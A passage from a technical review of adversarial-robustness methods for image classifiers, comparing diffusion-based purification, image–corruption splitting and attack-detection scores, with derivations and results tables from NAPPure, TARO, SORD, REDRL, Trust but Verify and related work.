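| Additive, ℓ∞ | 3.1 | 47.9 | 60.7 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

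NAPPure averaged 70.8% on blur, occlusion and distortion, compared with 43.2% for DiffPure, the better of the two standard purifiers, and 33.8% for adversarial training. Its advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where NAPPure averaged 30.3% on these three attacks and DiffPure 23.9%. On blur alone, the two were less than one point apart.

The main version of NAPPure must be given the type of perturbation in advance, leaving only its parameters to estimate. The last column of the table shows a version that chains all four types together and learns how strongly to apply each one. It still beats the other defences on the three non-additive attacks, but scores about 14 points lower than the main version. On additive attacks it falls below LM, so allowing for more types of perturbation can weaken the defence. When the attacker combined all four types in one image, this version reached 54.5%, against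 30% for DiffPure.

A tuning experiment on distortion comes close to comparing the method with and without the attack component, though its attacks targeted only the undefended classifier. Setting λ₂ to zero disconnects ε from the clean estimate, and this gave an accuracy of 45% to 48%. The best setting, λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 5, gave 57%, but raising λ₁ to 1 at the same λ₂ lowered accuracy to 6%. The attack component can therefore raise accuracy or sharply reduce it, depending on the weights, which Nan and colleagues chose using examples of the attack type.

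Running the algorithm longer isn't always better either. Against occlusion, accuracy rose from 63.5% after 100 steps to 74.2% after 500, then fell to 60.7% after 1,000. Nan and colleagues suspect that the extra steps over-optimise the perturbation parameters. If so, the pair that minimises the loss is not the true split, and the method's accuracy depends partly on stopping early, as it did in Defense-GAN.

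### Why a quadratic penalty adds nothing

For additive attacks, NAPPure uses φ(ε) = ‖ε‖². Write r for the residual x' − x. For a given clean estimate x, the best ε minimises

λ₁‖ε‖² + λ₂‖r − ε‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives λ₁ε = λ₂(r − ε), and therefore

ε = λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂) · r

The estimated attack is just a scaled copy of the residual. Putting it back into the two terms leaves

λ₁λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂) · ‖x' − x‖²

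This is an ordinary fidelity term that keeps the clean estimate close to the suspect image. A purifier with no attack variable could use the same term and reach exactly the same best clean estimate. With the GTSRB settings, λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 3, the estimated attack is 97% of the residual and the fidelity term has a weight of 0.097.

Nan and colleagues point out a related collapse when p(ε) is uniform. Every perturbation is then equally likely, so ε can absorb any mismatch without penalty. This leaves only log p(x), which is LM's objective, and the clean estimate is linked to the suspect image only by the starting point.

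NAPPure still beat LM on additive attacks, by 4 points on GTSRB and almost 13 on CIFAR-10. The algebra shows that the split itself can't explain this gain, at least if the algorithm reaches the minimum. The gain could come from the fidelity term, different tuning, or the limited number of steps. Adding a fidelity term of weight 0.097 to LM would be a simple control.

Any gain from the split must come from structure in p(ε). An ℓ1 penalty, for instance, turns the fidelity term into the Huber loss. Or suppose that the attack lies along a known direction d of length 1 but has unknown strength. Eliminating the strength leaves

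λ₂‖r − (dᵀr)d‖²

The part of the residual along d now carries no penalty, so it no longer pulls the clean estimate towards the attacked image. An attack dictionary removes the penalty along many directions.

With non-additive attacks, f supplies the structure. A 5 × 5 blur kernel has 25 numbers, far too few to represent an arbitrary change to a colour image with 3,072 pixel values. A distortion field for the same image has 2,048 numbers, and NAPPure did worst on distortion. The size of the field may not be the reason, because distortion also did the most damage to the undefended network.

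### A second diffusion model for the corruption

Training a diffusion model on examples of the corruption is another way to give p(ε) structure. *Removing Structured Noise using Diffusion Models* (Stevens, van Gorp et al., 2023) trains one model on clean images and another on corruptions, and combines them only when there is an image to separate. The estimates of the clean image and the corruption both start as pure noise. At each step, each model denoises its own estimate, and the method then shifts both so that their sum moves closer to the observed image. The result is a random sample from the plausible splits, so repeated runs could in principle show how ambiguous a split is.

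On celebrity faces mixed half and half with MNIST digits, the method recovered the faces in more detail than an earlier method built on normalizing flows (invertible generative networks). A GAN with no model of the corruption removed the digits but could not reproduce the faces accurately. The two-model method also worked on some corruptions it hadn't trained on. When letters and other characters replaced the digits, it restored the faces with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 25.9 decibels, compared with 22.6 for the flows. An increase of 10 decibels means one tenth of the squared error.

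A visible digit looks nothing like a face, so separating the two is much easier than finding a faint perturbation. To model attacks, the second model, like the attack dictionary, would need a training set of perturbations, and it could miss an attack computed in a new way.

*Listening to the Noise* (2024) has a weaker requirement, closer to NAPPure's, because it assumes the noise comes from a known family with unknown parameters. It recovers those parameters together with the image using a Gibbs sampler, which alternates between drawing an image given the parameters and drawing parameters given the image.

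### A known location with unknown content

Kheirandish and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Support-Guided OOD Removal with Diffusion*, assume nothing about what the corruption looks like, but require a map of the pixels it covers. Their method, SORD, uses a single diffusion model, trained on clean images:

1. Ignore the pixels inside the marked region and have the diffusion model fill it in several times.
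2. Measure how much these versions disagree, as an estimate of the remaining uncertainty.
3. Subtract each version from the observed image. Inside the region, the difference contains the corruption and any error in the filling.
4. Add noise to this difference in proportion to the uncertainty, and denoise it.
5. Subtract the denoised corruption from the observed image, then add noise to the result and denoise it too. Leave the pixels outside the region unchanged.
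6. Repeat from the second step until the uncertainty stops falling much, and return the average of the versions.

Oddly, the fourth step uses the clean-image model to denoise an estimate of the corruption. Kheirandish and Fridovich-Keil justify this as a way to correct fine errors.

The next table gives the PSNR inside the corrupted region for 100 celebrity faces. The two-model columns give results for the method of Stevens and colleagues, with and without the map.

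| Added corruption | Filling in only | Two models | Two models and map | SORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 19.9 | 25.8 | 22.5 | 27.2 |
| Patch of a natural image | 16.8 | 18.9 | 19.4 | 22.0 |
| CIFAR-10 patch | 17.3 | 14.4 | 15.3 | 22.1 |

SORD did best in all three cases, so corrupted pixels still carry useful information about the image underneath. With CIFAR-10 patches, the two-model method did worse than discarding the corrupted region. A patch of a photograph probably shares more structure with a face than a digit does, which makes the split more ambiguous.

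SORD might suit an adversarial patch, but it needs a map of the corrupted pixels, and finding the patch already largely settles whether there was an attack. Marking too many pixels does little harm, but missing corrupted ones does much more, because SORD treats every pixel outside the map as clean. An ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel, so SORD would have no clean region to start from.

### Low-rank corruptions and outliers

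Several video frames can provide structure that a single image can't. *Nuclear Diffusion Models for Low-Rank Background Suppression in Videos* (Stevens, Nolan et al., 2025) adapts robust PCA to ultrasound videos of the heart, in which haze hides the tissue. The haze changes little from frame to frame, so the low-rank part represents it. Ordinary robust PCA would represent the moving tissue with the sparse part, but real tissue isn't sparse, so the sparsity penalty removes some of it. The new method replaces that penalty with a diffusion model of the tissue and keeps the low-rank penalty for the haze.

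Each step denoises the tissue in every frame separately, then adjusts both the tissue and the haze to fit the video. The method gave more contrast than robust PCA and better preserved the distribution of tissue brightness, though there are no haze-free versions of the same videos for comparison. An attack would fit this model if the attacker added nearly the same perturbation to every frame.

To limit the influence of outliers without estimating them, Yang and colleagues multiply the log-likelihood of each measurement by

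w(r) = 1/√(1 + r²/c²)

where r is the residual and c is a threshold that the method adjusts during denoising. A residual equal to c gets a weight of 0.71, and one ten times as large gets 0.10. The product r·w(r) never exceeds c in size, which is one of the two conditions in their robustness proof. The other limits how fast the weight may change.

### Purification without an attack variable

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which needs no model of the attack. It adds moderate Gaussian noise to the suspect image, then uses the diffusion model to denoise it from that noise level back to zero. According to *NADD* (2026), the usual rationale is that the noise dilutes the perturbation until the denoiser no longer restores it.

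Adding Gaussian noise to an attacked image dilutes the perturbation but does not remove it. Suppose an attack changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 1.74. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is about 16 times as large as the change in any one value. But someone who knew both the clean and the attacked image could still tell, 96% of the time, which one the noise had been added to, because the small changes add up. For an ℓ2 attack of length 0.5, the figure is only 69%. Much of DiffPure's protection must therefore come from the denoiser's tendency not to rebuild the perturbation.

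*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (2023) describes a trade-off in choosing the noise level. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much removes content the classifier needs. The paper replaces the fixed denoising sequence with direct optimisation of the image.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, combine several noise levels. A denoiser working at high noise gives a coarse estimate u_c, which retains little of the attack but loses detail. At lower noise it gives a finer estimate u_f, which keeps more of both. TARO moves the image towards

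u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

and repeats with fresh noise. With γ = 1 the target is the fine estimate, and with γ above 1 it overshoots in the same direction. If the coarse estimate of a pixel is 0.40 and the fine one 0.50, γ = 1.5 gives a target of 0.55. Against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, this setting gave 87% accuracy, but γ = 3 amplified the differences too much and gave 56%.

### Does a model of the attack still help?

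Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, had earlier combined a diffusion model with a p(ε) learned from adversarial perturbations. Their method, AAOpt, minimises

−log p(x) − λ log p_pert(x − x')

where p_pert is the learned model. The whole residual counts as attack, so there is no unexplained part to absorb the denoiser's errors.

Adding this attack model to TARO directly tests the attack model's value. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks on the purifier and classifier together, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The consistency penalty in the last row discourages disagreement between the coarse and fine estimates and uses no attack data.

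| Method | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 51.3 | 82.1 |
| AAOpt | 85.1 | 86.4 |
| TARO | 88.3 | 69.2 |
| TARO with attack model | 86.9 | 88.2 |
| TARO with consistency penalty | 87.8 | 89.0 |

The attack model raised accuracy against ℓ2 attacks by 19 points, but the consistency penalty did just as well without using any information about attacks. The attack model made little difference against ℓ∞ attacks. On these figures, using the clean-image model better can replace an explicit model of the attack.

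The results favour the attack model more in a harder test, where the attack took account of the full optimisation process instead of a one-step approximation to it. TARO's accuracy was 71.1% alone and 87.5% with the attack model. The test used only 128 images, but a 16-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Wesego and Rooshenas do not report results for the consistency penalty in this test, so it is unknown whether the penalty would have closed the gap again. The attack model also has to train on generated attacks, so the defence depends on the kinds of attack in its training set.

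### Repair without an alarm

Half of the main methods have faced attacks, and the other half only ordinary corruption.

| Method | What it assumes about the corruption | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| NAPPure | Known type, unknown parameters | Attacks |
| AAOpt | Resembles perturbations in a training set | Attacks |
| DiffPure | Weak enough for added noise to mask | Attacks |
| TARO | Survives less in coarse estimates than in fine ones | Attacks |
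| Two diffusion models | Resembles corruptions in a training set | Digits, characters and patterned noise |
| SORD | Known location | Digits, image patches, watermarks, shadows and sounds |
| Nuclear Diffusion | Changes little between frames | Haze in heart ultrasound |
| Robust diffusion sampling | Produces a few large errors | Outliers in measurements |

Most of these methods repair images but don't flag attacks. Those with an explicit corruption estimate could use it as a detection score, but a nonzero estimate doesn't mean that the image was attacked. Under a quadratic penalty, NAPPure estimates a nonzero perturbation whenever its clean estimate differs from the input. Even on clean images, these differences can change the classifier's label. The undefended CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 96.7% of clean images correctly, but only 84.4% after the distortion version of NAPPure had processed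 them.

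## From a split to an alarm

A split produces an estimated clean image and an estimated attack, but no decision about whether anyone attacked the input. A flagging method has to turn these estimates into a single number and compare it with a threshold. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples*, treats flagging as a choice between two hypotheses:

- H₀: x' = x (no attack)
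- H₁: x' = x + δ (attack)

The aim is to miss as few attacks as possible while keeping the probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit α.

### Four scores

The scores use two fitting errors. The generator works alone in the first, and the second allows an attack component:

E₀ = min over z of ½‖x' − G(z)‖²

E₁ = min over z, s of ½‖x' − G(z) − s‖² + λ‖s‖₁

Write ẑ and ŝ for the code and the attack component that give E₁, and f for the classifier.

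| Score | Definition | Alarm if |
|---|---|---|
| Attack size | ‖ŝ‖₂ | above a threshold |
| Error drop | E₀ − E₁ | above a threshold |
| Label change | compares f(x') with f(G(ẑ)) | the labels differ |
| Generator error | E₀ | above a threshold |

With an attack dictionary, D_a c replaces s and the block penalty replaces the ℓ1 norm. Only the generator error can be computed without a model of the attack.

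The flat grey generator of five pixels shows how the scores can disagree. Suppose the classifier adds the first, third and fifth pixels, subtracts the other two, and outputs "B" if the total is above 2.3 and "A" otherwise. The next table gives the scores for four inputs at λ = 0.4. The first two are attacks on the clean image (2, 2, 2, 2, 2), which the classifier labels "A".

| Input | Attack size | Error drop | Label change | Generator error |
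|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack: (2, 2, 2, 2, 5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | yes | 3.6 |
| FGSM attack, ε = 0.1: (2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9, 2.1) | 0 | 0 | yes | 0.024 |
| Clean: (2.2, 1.9, 2, 2.1, 1.8) | 0 | 0 | no | 0.05 |
| Clean, with a real bright spot: (2, 2, 2, 2, 2.8) | 0.3 | 0.036 | yes | 0.256 |

All four scores separate the one-pixel attack from the ordinary clean image. (Its attack size and error drop are equal only by coincidence; at λ = 0.2 they would be 2.75 and 3.03.) The attack component captures none of the FGSM attack, and the generator error is lower for this attack than for either clean image. Only the label change detects it, but the label also changes for the clean image with the bright spot, because the generator can't reproduce the spot. A threshold of 1 on the attack size would avoid that false alarm.

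### Why the error drop is never negative

The search for E₁ includes s = 0, where the penalty is zero. With s = 0 and the code that gave E₀, the objective equals E₀, so its minimum can't be higher than E₀. The error drop is therefore zero or positive for every image, attacked or not. The same holds for an attack dictionary, whose penalty is also zero when all its weights are zero.

For a clean image, the error drop is positive whenever the generator alone leaves a residual above λ in some pixel. The bright spot leaves 0.64. A more flexible attack component produces a larger drop on clean images. If the component can reproduce any image without a penalty, E₁ is always zero and the drop equals the generator error.

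With a real generator, the computed drop may still be negative, because the joint search can get stuck at a worse code than the one the generator-only search found. This would not happen if the joint search started from the generator-only solution, as BSD-GAN does, and accepted only steps that lower the objective.

The generalised likelihood ratio test compares best fits in a similar way. In *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2021) estimate the perturbation together with the class, although only the class is of interest. For two classes in Gaussian noise, they show that the test's performance approaches that of the best worst-case defence as the number of dimensions grows. But the test chooses between classes and allows a perturbation under each one, so it has no hypothesis that the input was not attacked.

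For an ℓ∞ budget, *Adversarially Robust Classification based on GLRT* (2020) estimates the perturbation separately in each coordinate, where the best fit clips the residual to the range from −ε to ε. With ε = 0.1, this attack component lowers the error of the clean image (2.2, 1.9, 2, 2.1, 1.8) by 0.04, from 0.05 to 0.01. It lowers the error of the FGSM attack by only 0.024, from 0.024 to zero. The clean image therefore scores higher, so even an attack model with exactly the right form and budget isn't enough if clean images leave residuals of the same size.

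### Setting the threshold

Since clean images can have positive scores, the threshold has to be set using clean data. *MagNet* (2017), a defence built on autoencoders, chose its threshold on a validation set of clean images to keep the false alarm rate below a fixed limit. This requires no attacked images, but the clean images must not come from the generator's training data, because the generator probably fits those images unusually well.

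Conformal prediction lets this procedure guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains for outlier detection. To keep the rate at or below 1%, a designer can score 999 held-out clean images and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A new clean image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it scores above the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000. The guarantee holds for any score and any generator, however poor. A limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 clean images, with the highest score as the threshold.

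The 1% is an average over all the sets of clean images that the designer might have drawn. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the fact that the rate for any one set follows a beta distribution. If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 999 scores, the true rate is above 1% about 46% of the time. A designer who wants 95% confidence that it is below 1% has to use the fifth-highest score, which lowers the average rate to 0.5% and misses more attacks. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves a bound on the false alarm rate that holds for all thresholds at once, so the designer can compare thresholds before choosing one.

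Attacked images hidden among the supposedly clean ones usually raise the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that such contamination often pushes the false alarm rate well below its target, and the detector can miss substantially more outliers as a result. If the hidden outliers score lower than the clean data, as FGSM-attacked images do on generator error, the threshold can fall instead and cause too many false alarms.

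Changing the threshold does not make a score better at separating clean images from attacked ones. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of language-model classifiers, likewise notes that calibration selects a threshold with few false alarms but leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Any threshold on generator error low enough to catch the FGSM attack in the table would also flag both clean images.

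For some attacks, no score would work. In Smirnov's model, the clean data are many independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1. The attacker sees them and may add a to each number, subtract a from it, or leave it unchanged. For a = 1, reliable detection is possible only if the attacker has to change more than about 99% of the numbers. For a = 3, the figure is about 27%. Below these limits, the attacker can choose the changes so that the altered numbers still look like independent Gaussian draws, so no test can detect the attack.

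Random changes are much easier to detect. Changing 784 such numbers by 0.5 each, with random signs, would raise the sum of their squares by about five standard deviations, and generator error is also a sum of squares. An attacker who sees the data can avoid this rise by choosing the signs. However, the model leaves out that a real attacker must also make the classifier err, and it treats a generator's residuals as independent Gaussian numbers, which they are not.

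### Label changes on clean images

The label change needs no threshold, but it can still cause false alarms. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) gives two conditions for a purifier P:

- f(P(x')) = f(x), so that purification restores the label of an attacked image
- f(P(x)) = f(x), so that it leaves the label of a clean image alone

If both conditions always held, checking for a label change after purification would detect every successful attack and raise no false alarms. A successful attack makes f(x') differ from f(x), and purification would restore the label f(x), while a clean image would keep its label. In practice, the detector misses an attack when the purified image keeps the wrong label, and raises a false alarm when purification changes the label of a clean image.

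These false alarms can be frequent. The distortion version of NAPPure lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images enough that it must have changed the labels of at least 12.3% of them. According to *NADD*, diffusion purifiers can change a label when they add enough noise to move an image closer to another class than to its own, because the denoiser then reconstructs it as a member of the wrong class.

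Comparing the classifier's probabilities instead of its labels gives a score with an adjustable threshold. *MagNet* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two lists of class probabilities and measures how far each list lies from the average. It can detect a fall in confidence from 90% to 60% that leaves the label unchanged. If the classifier is almost certain of the same class both times, the divergence is nearly zero, so *MagNet* divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant greater than 1 before converting them to probabilities. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) applies the same idea to voices. It flags a recording if purification changes the verification score by more than a threshold set using only clean recordings.

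### Attack typing has no "not attacked" option

The "attack detectors" of Thaker and colleagues return the norm whose attack block leaves the smallest error, without using any of these scores. They therefore label even a clean input as an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack. If all the attack weights are zero, every block leaves the same error, and the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

In 2023, Thaker and colleagues reported an average typing accuracy of 49.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 56% on CIFAR-10, in addition to the 83.7% on MNIST. The tests used only attacked images, so these figures don't measure how often a detector flags an image. Two detectors using this typing method could have the same typing accuracy even if one flagged every image and the other flagged none.

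To add a "not attacked" option, the method would have to compare the best attack block's error with that of a fit that has no attack component, and output "not attacked" unless the block lowered the error by more than a margin t. The margin is needed because allowing an attack component never makes the best fit worse, so choosing the smaller error wouldn't be enough.

That margin can't be close to zero. Without a penalty, a block of 200 columns would remove about a quarter of the squared residual of a clean MNIST digit even if the residual pointed in a random direction, and the best of 30 blocks would remove somewhat more. So the designer would have to set t on held-out clean images, using the same search over all the blocks.

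The 2022 algorithm would also need to change how it sets λ_a. It chooses a separate value for each image, so the penalty for using the dictionary varies and the images' error drops are hard to compare. Using the same λ_a for every image would solve this. An evaluation of the new method would have to include clean images and report how many of them the method flags, what share of attacks it flags, and how accurately it identifies the type of each flagged attack.

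Thaker and colleagues cite other work on reverse engineering in which a trained network both decides whether an image is corrupted and predicts attributes of the attack.

### Defense-GAN as a detector

Published flagging results for generators mostly concern generator error, which needs no split. Samangouei and colleagues proposed in 2018 to flag an image if

‖G(z*) − x'‖² > θ

where z* is the code that Defense-GAN finds by inversion. They computed this error for the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test images and for FGSM versions of the same images, attacked through a substitute network. They published ROC curves for different settings but did not recommend a value of θ, so the paper gives no single detection rate or false alarm rate.

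Detection improved with more descent steps and especially with more random restarts. A poor search leaves a large error on clean images too, which makes them harder to distinguish from attacked ones. With 100 steps and one restart, a classifier trained on reconstructed digits labelled only 70% of clean MNIST reconstructions correctly, compared with 98% with ten restarts. But a search with 200 steps and ten restarts took about 0.7 seconds per image on one graphics card of the time, so a million images would take about eight days.

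Very small perturbations were hard to detect at low false alarm rates. Apart from pixels that reach the limits of the scale, the squared length of an FGSM perturbation is proportional to ε², so reducing ε from 0.3 to 0.1 makes it nine times smaller, while the generator's error on the clean image stays the same.

Newer generative models offer similar scores. *FlowPure* (2025) purifies images with a continuous normalizing flow, a model that moves an image step by step towards the clean data. It flags an image if the initial velocity is above a threshold, assuming that attacked images lie further from the clean data. The paper describes its detection results as preliminary.

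### "Trust but Verify"

In *Trust but Verify*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019) used the classifier's label to choose the generator. They trained ten DCGANs on MNIST, one for each digit. If the classifier labels an image as a 9, their method looks for the closest match that the generator of 9s can produce, and flags the image if the mean squared error between the two is too large.

When an attacker disguises a 4 as a 9, most of the error comes from the difference between a real 4 and the nearest 9, and the perturbation itself can be very faint. In a test with single images, a clean 9 had an error of 0.08, and attacked images of the other digits had errors between 0.81 and 1.44. The disguised 4 had the lowest of these, as expected, since a 4 is shaped much like a 9. The method scales each image so that its pixels have a variance of 1, so a uniform grey image would give an error of roughly 1.

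A theorem in the paper gives a condition under which the method detects an attack. Suppose an attack δ makes the classifier choose a wrong class i, and the detector flags any image more than r from the nearest image of that class. If the clean image is at distance d from class i, the attacked image is at least d − ‖δ‖₂ from that class, by the triangle inequality. The detector therefore detects every successful attack shorter than d − r. With d = 10 and r = 3, that limit is 7. The theorem assumes that the generator can produce all the clean images of a class and no others, and that the search finds the one closest to the attacked image.

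Real generators imitate images of other classes too closely, so Yi and colleagues added a penalty of 100‖z‖² to the search to discourage unusual codes. Without it, the generator of 9s could imitate an attacked 0 with an error of 0.53. The penalty raised this error to 0.98 and the error for a clean 9 from 0.01 to 0.08.

They then tested each of the ten generators on 90 clean and 90 FGSM-attacked images, using a threshold of 0.30 throughout. The table shows the results.

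| Generator | Clean images flagged | Attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 4.44% | 96.67% |
| Digit 5 | 1.11% | 100% |
| Digit 8 | 3.33% | 100% |
| Digit 9 | 1.11% | 100% |
| Digits 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 0% | 100% |
| **All ten** | 1% | 99.67% |

The detector raised 9 false alarms on 900 clean images and missed 3 of 900 attacks. These are good rates, but the test was easy. MNIST digits are simple to generate, and the clean images included only those that the classifier had labelled correctly. A clean 4 that the classifier mistakes for a 9 would probably cause an alarm. The paper also doesn't describe a separate set of images for choosing the threshold. With zero false alarms among 90 images, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

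The method is also hard to compare with Defense-GAN because it chooses among class generators, whereas Defense-GAN uses one generator for all classes. An attack dictionary could be added to either method. No published test shows, with the same generator and images, whether an explicit split would flag attacks better than generator error alone.

### When attacks are rare

Let p be the share of inputs that are attacked, t the true positive rate and q the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

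pt / (pt + (1 − p)q)

Suppose one input in 1,000 is attacked, and the detector flags 95% of attacked images and 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 attacks, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean images. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 1.9%.

Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 2%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. With the overall rates from *Trust but Verify*, about 9% of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real at a 95% detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%. Setting a conformal threshold at that level requires more than 1,000 held-out clean images, and estimating the rate precisely requires many more.

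Requiring two scores to agree could also reduce false alarms. If each score had the original rates and their errors were independent, requiring both would flag 90% of attacks and 0.25% of clean images, and about 27% of alarms would be real. But scores from the same split are unlikely to be independent, because a generator that can't draw a mole can cause a large generator error, a large attack component and a changed label at once.

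## Trained detectors and detectors that do not split the image

Generator error measures only the size of a residual, but its pattern can also reveal an attack. In the five-pixel example with the flat grey generator, the most damaging pattern is (1, −1, 1, −1, 1), which raises the pixels that the classifier adds and lowers those it subtracts. The table gives the cosine between each residual and that pattern, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

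| Input | Length of residual | Cosine with the attack pattern |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM attack: (2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9, 2.1) | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Clean: (2.2, 1.9, 2, 2.1, 1.8) | 0.32 | 0 |
| Clean, with a real bright spot: (2, 2, 2, 2, 2.8) | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| One-pixel attack: (2, 2, 2, 2, 5) | 2.68 | 0.40 |

A rule that flags every cosine above 0.7 catches the FGSM attack without a false alarm and needs no attack component. A classifier trained on example residuals could learn this rule. But the rule misses the one-pixel attack, even though that attack has the largest residual, because the residual has the same shape as a real bright spot's. A detector that has learned one kind of attack can fail on another.

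### Wavelet residuals for patches

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups trained networks on residuals. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, trained one to detect patches on CIFAR-10 images. They estimated the clean image with a wavelet denoiser, which represents an image as a sum of local patterns at several scales and shrinks the weak ones. It smooths the image without a learned model of what objects such as ships or frogs look like, so the residual of a clean image contains edges and fine texture. The detector has to learn to tell these from a patch.

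The detector was a small network with three hidden layers. It was trained on clean images, with and without random noise, and on PGD patches with sides of 4 to 8 pixels and changes of at most 8/255 or 16/255. The table shows how it performed on new patches.

| Largest change within the patch | Attacks that fooled the classifier | AUROC | False alarm rate when detecting 95% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
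| 8/255 | 15.9% | 0.934 | 25.75% |
| 16/255 | 25.6% | 0.982 | 6.67% |
| 64/255 | 62.8% | 0.9995 | 0.03% |
| No limit | 82.2% | 0.9999 | 0.00% |

The detector worked best on patches much stronger than any in its training set. Faint patches were the hardest to detect, although the network had trained on patches of that strength. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an older detector that measures an image's distances to its nearest neighbours among training images, did worse on stronger patches, with its false alarm rate rising from 54% on the faintest patches to 89% on unlimited ones.

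Very small patches may leave little trace in the residual, so Arvinte and colleagues added a second test that flags an image if the classifier's two highest outputs differ by less than a chosen margin. With a margin of 3, the combined detector caught 298 of 300 successful one-pixel attacks, while the residual network alone caught 60%.

Repeated attempts were a bigger problem. At the same margin, an attacker who knew nothing about the detector could evade it on 92% of test images by trying every patch position. Raising the margin to 8 protected about half the images, with a false alarm rate of 17%.

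### REDRL

REDRL, introduced in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021), also uses a trained network to estimate the clean image. A second network classifies the attack from the residual and the input image together. Its classes are PGD, DeepFool, two versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a patch attack and "clean", so REDRL can label an image as unattacked, unlike the attack typing of Thaker and colleagues.

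The two networks train together on images whose clean versions are known. The loss penalises pixel differences from the clean image, differences in the features that a standard network extracts, changes in the classifier's label, and wrong attack names. For each kind of image, the table compares the percentage that the second network named correctly with the percentage for a network given only the input image.

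| Kind of image | CIFAR-10, image only | CIFAR-10, with residual | Tiny ImageNet, image only | Tiny ImageNet, with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.0 | 100 | 62.5 | 99.7 |
| PGD | 73.5 | 99.9 | 88.7 | 99.9 |
| DeepFool | 56.2 | 97.4 | 53.2 | 75.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 73.4 | 96.6 | 28.0 | 66.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ | 33.4 | 74.1 | 24.2 | 57.7 |
| Patch | 58.4 | 99.9 | 73.8 | 99.6 |
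| **Overall** | 57.5 | 94.2 | 59.4 | 85.5 |

REDRL computes the residual from the image, so the residual cannot contain information that the image lacks. The gain must therefore come from making a faint pattern easier for the second network to find. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of more varied images, which makes the clean image harder to reconstruct.

REDRL raised a false alarm on none of the clean CIFAR-10 images and on 0.3% of those from Tiny ImageNet. It must flag at least as many attacks as it names correctly, since it still flags an attack that it mistakes for another kind. However, the test attacks were of the same five kinds as the training attacks, so the figures don't show how REDRL would handle a new kind.

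The residual in REDRL is not purely an estimate of the perturbation either, because the loss for misidentifying the attack also trains the reconstruction network, which can learn to leave marks in the residual that help identify the attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the second network recognised 75.3% of DeepFool attacks from the residual but only 64.0% from the true perturbation.

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, focused on recovering the perturbation from an image already assumed to be attacked. They found that a denoiser trained only for low pixel error did this poorly. The classifier gave the denoiser's clean estimates the same label as the true clean images in only 42.8% of cases. Adding a penalty for label disagreements raised this to 85.7% but also raised the average pixel error from 9.3 to 13.0. Small reconstruction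 error is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right perturbation.

### A residual that contains the class

In 2021, Yang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense*, designed a residual that is large even for clean images. A VAE reconstructs the image x as G(x), while a classifier learns to recognise the class from x − G(x) alone. Training minimises

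reconstruction loss + γ · classification loss

where γ sets the balance between the two. The classifier needs details such as a dog's ears and nose to stay in the residual, and the VAE takes the colours, background and lighting.

An explicit split aims for the reverse, with all the class information in the clean estimate and none in the attack component. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a classifier working from the residual alone reached 96.2% accuracy, about the same as an ordinary classifier on whole images. The ordinary classifier reached only 18.9% on G(x), so G(x) would be useless to it as a purified image.

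The size of this residual gives almost no sign of an attack. On a subset of ImageNet, its average ℓ2 length was 128 for clean images and 131 for attacked ones, with a standard deviation of more than 35 in both groups. But the attack mostly ends up in the residual. Perturbations with an average length of 39 changed the residual by 41 and G(x) by only 17.

Yang and colleagues therefore applied three existing detectors, kernel density, Mahalanobis and LID, to the residual instead of the image. Kernel density measures how close an image's network features are to those of clean training images. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the features are from the clean average, relative to how much clean features normally vary. The table gives AUROC for two of the attacks.

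| Detector | CIFAR-10 PGD, from image | CIFAR-10 PGD, from residual | ImageNet FGSM, from image | ImageNet FGSM, from residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.946 | 0.993 | 0.703 | 0.996 |
| LID | 0.932 | 0.976 | 0.859 | 0.999 |
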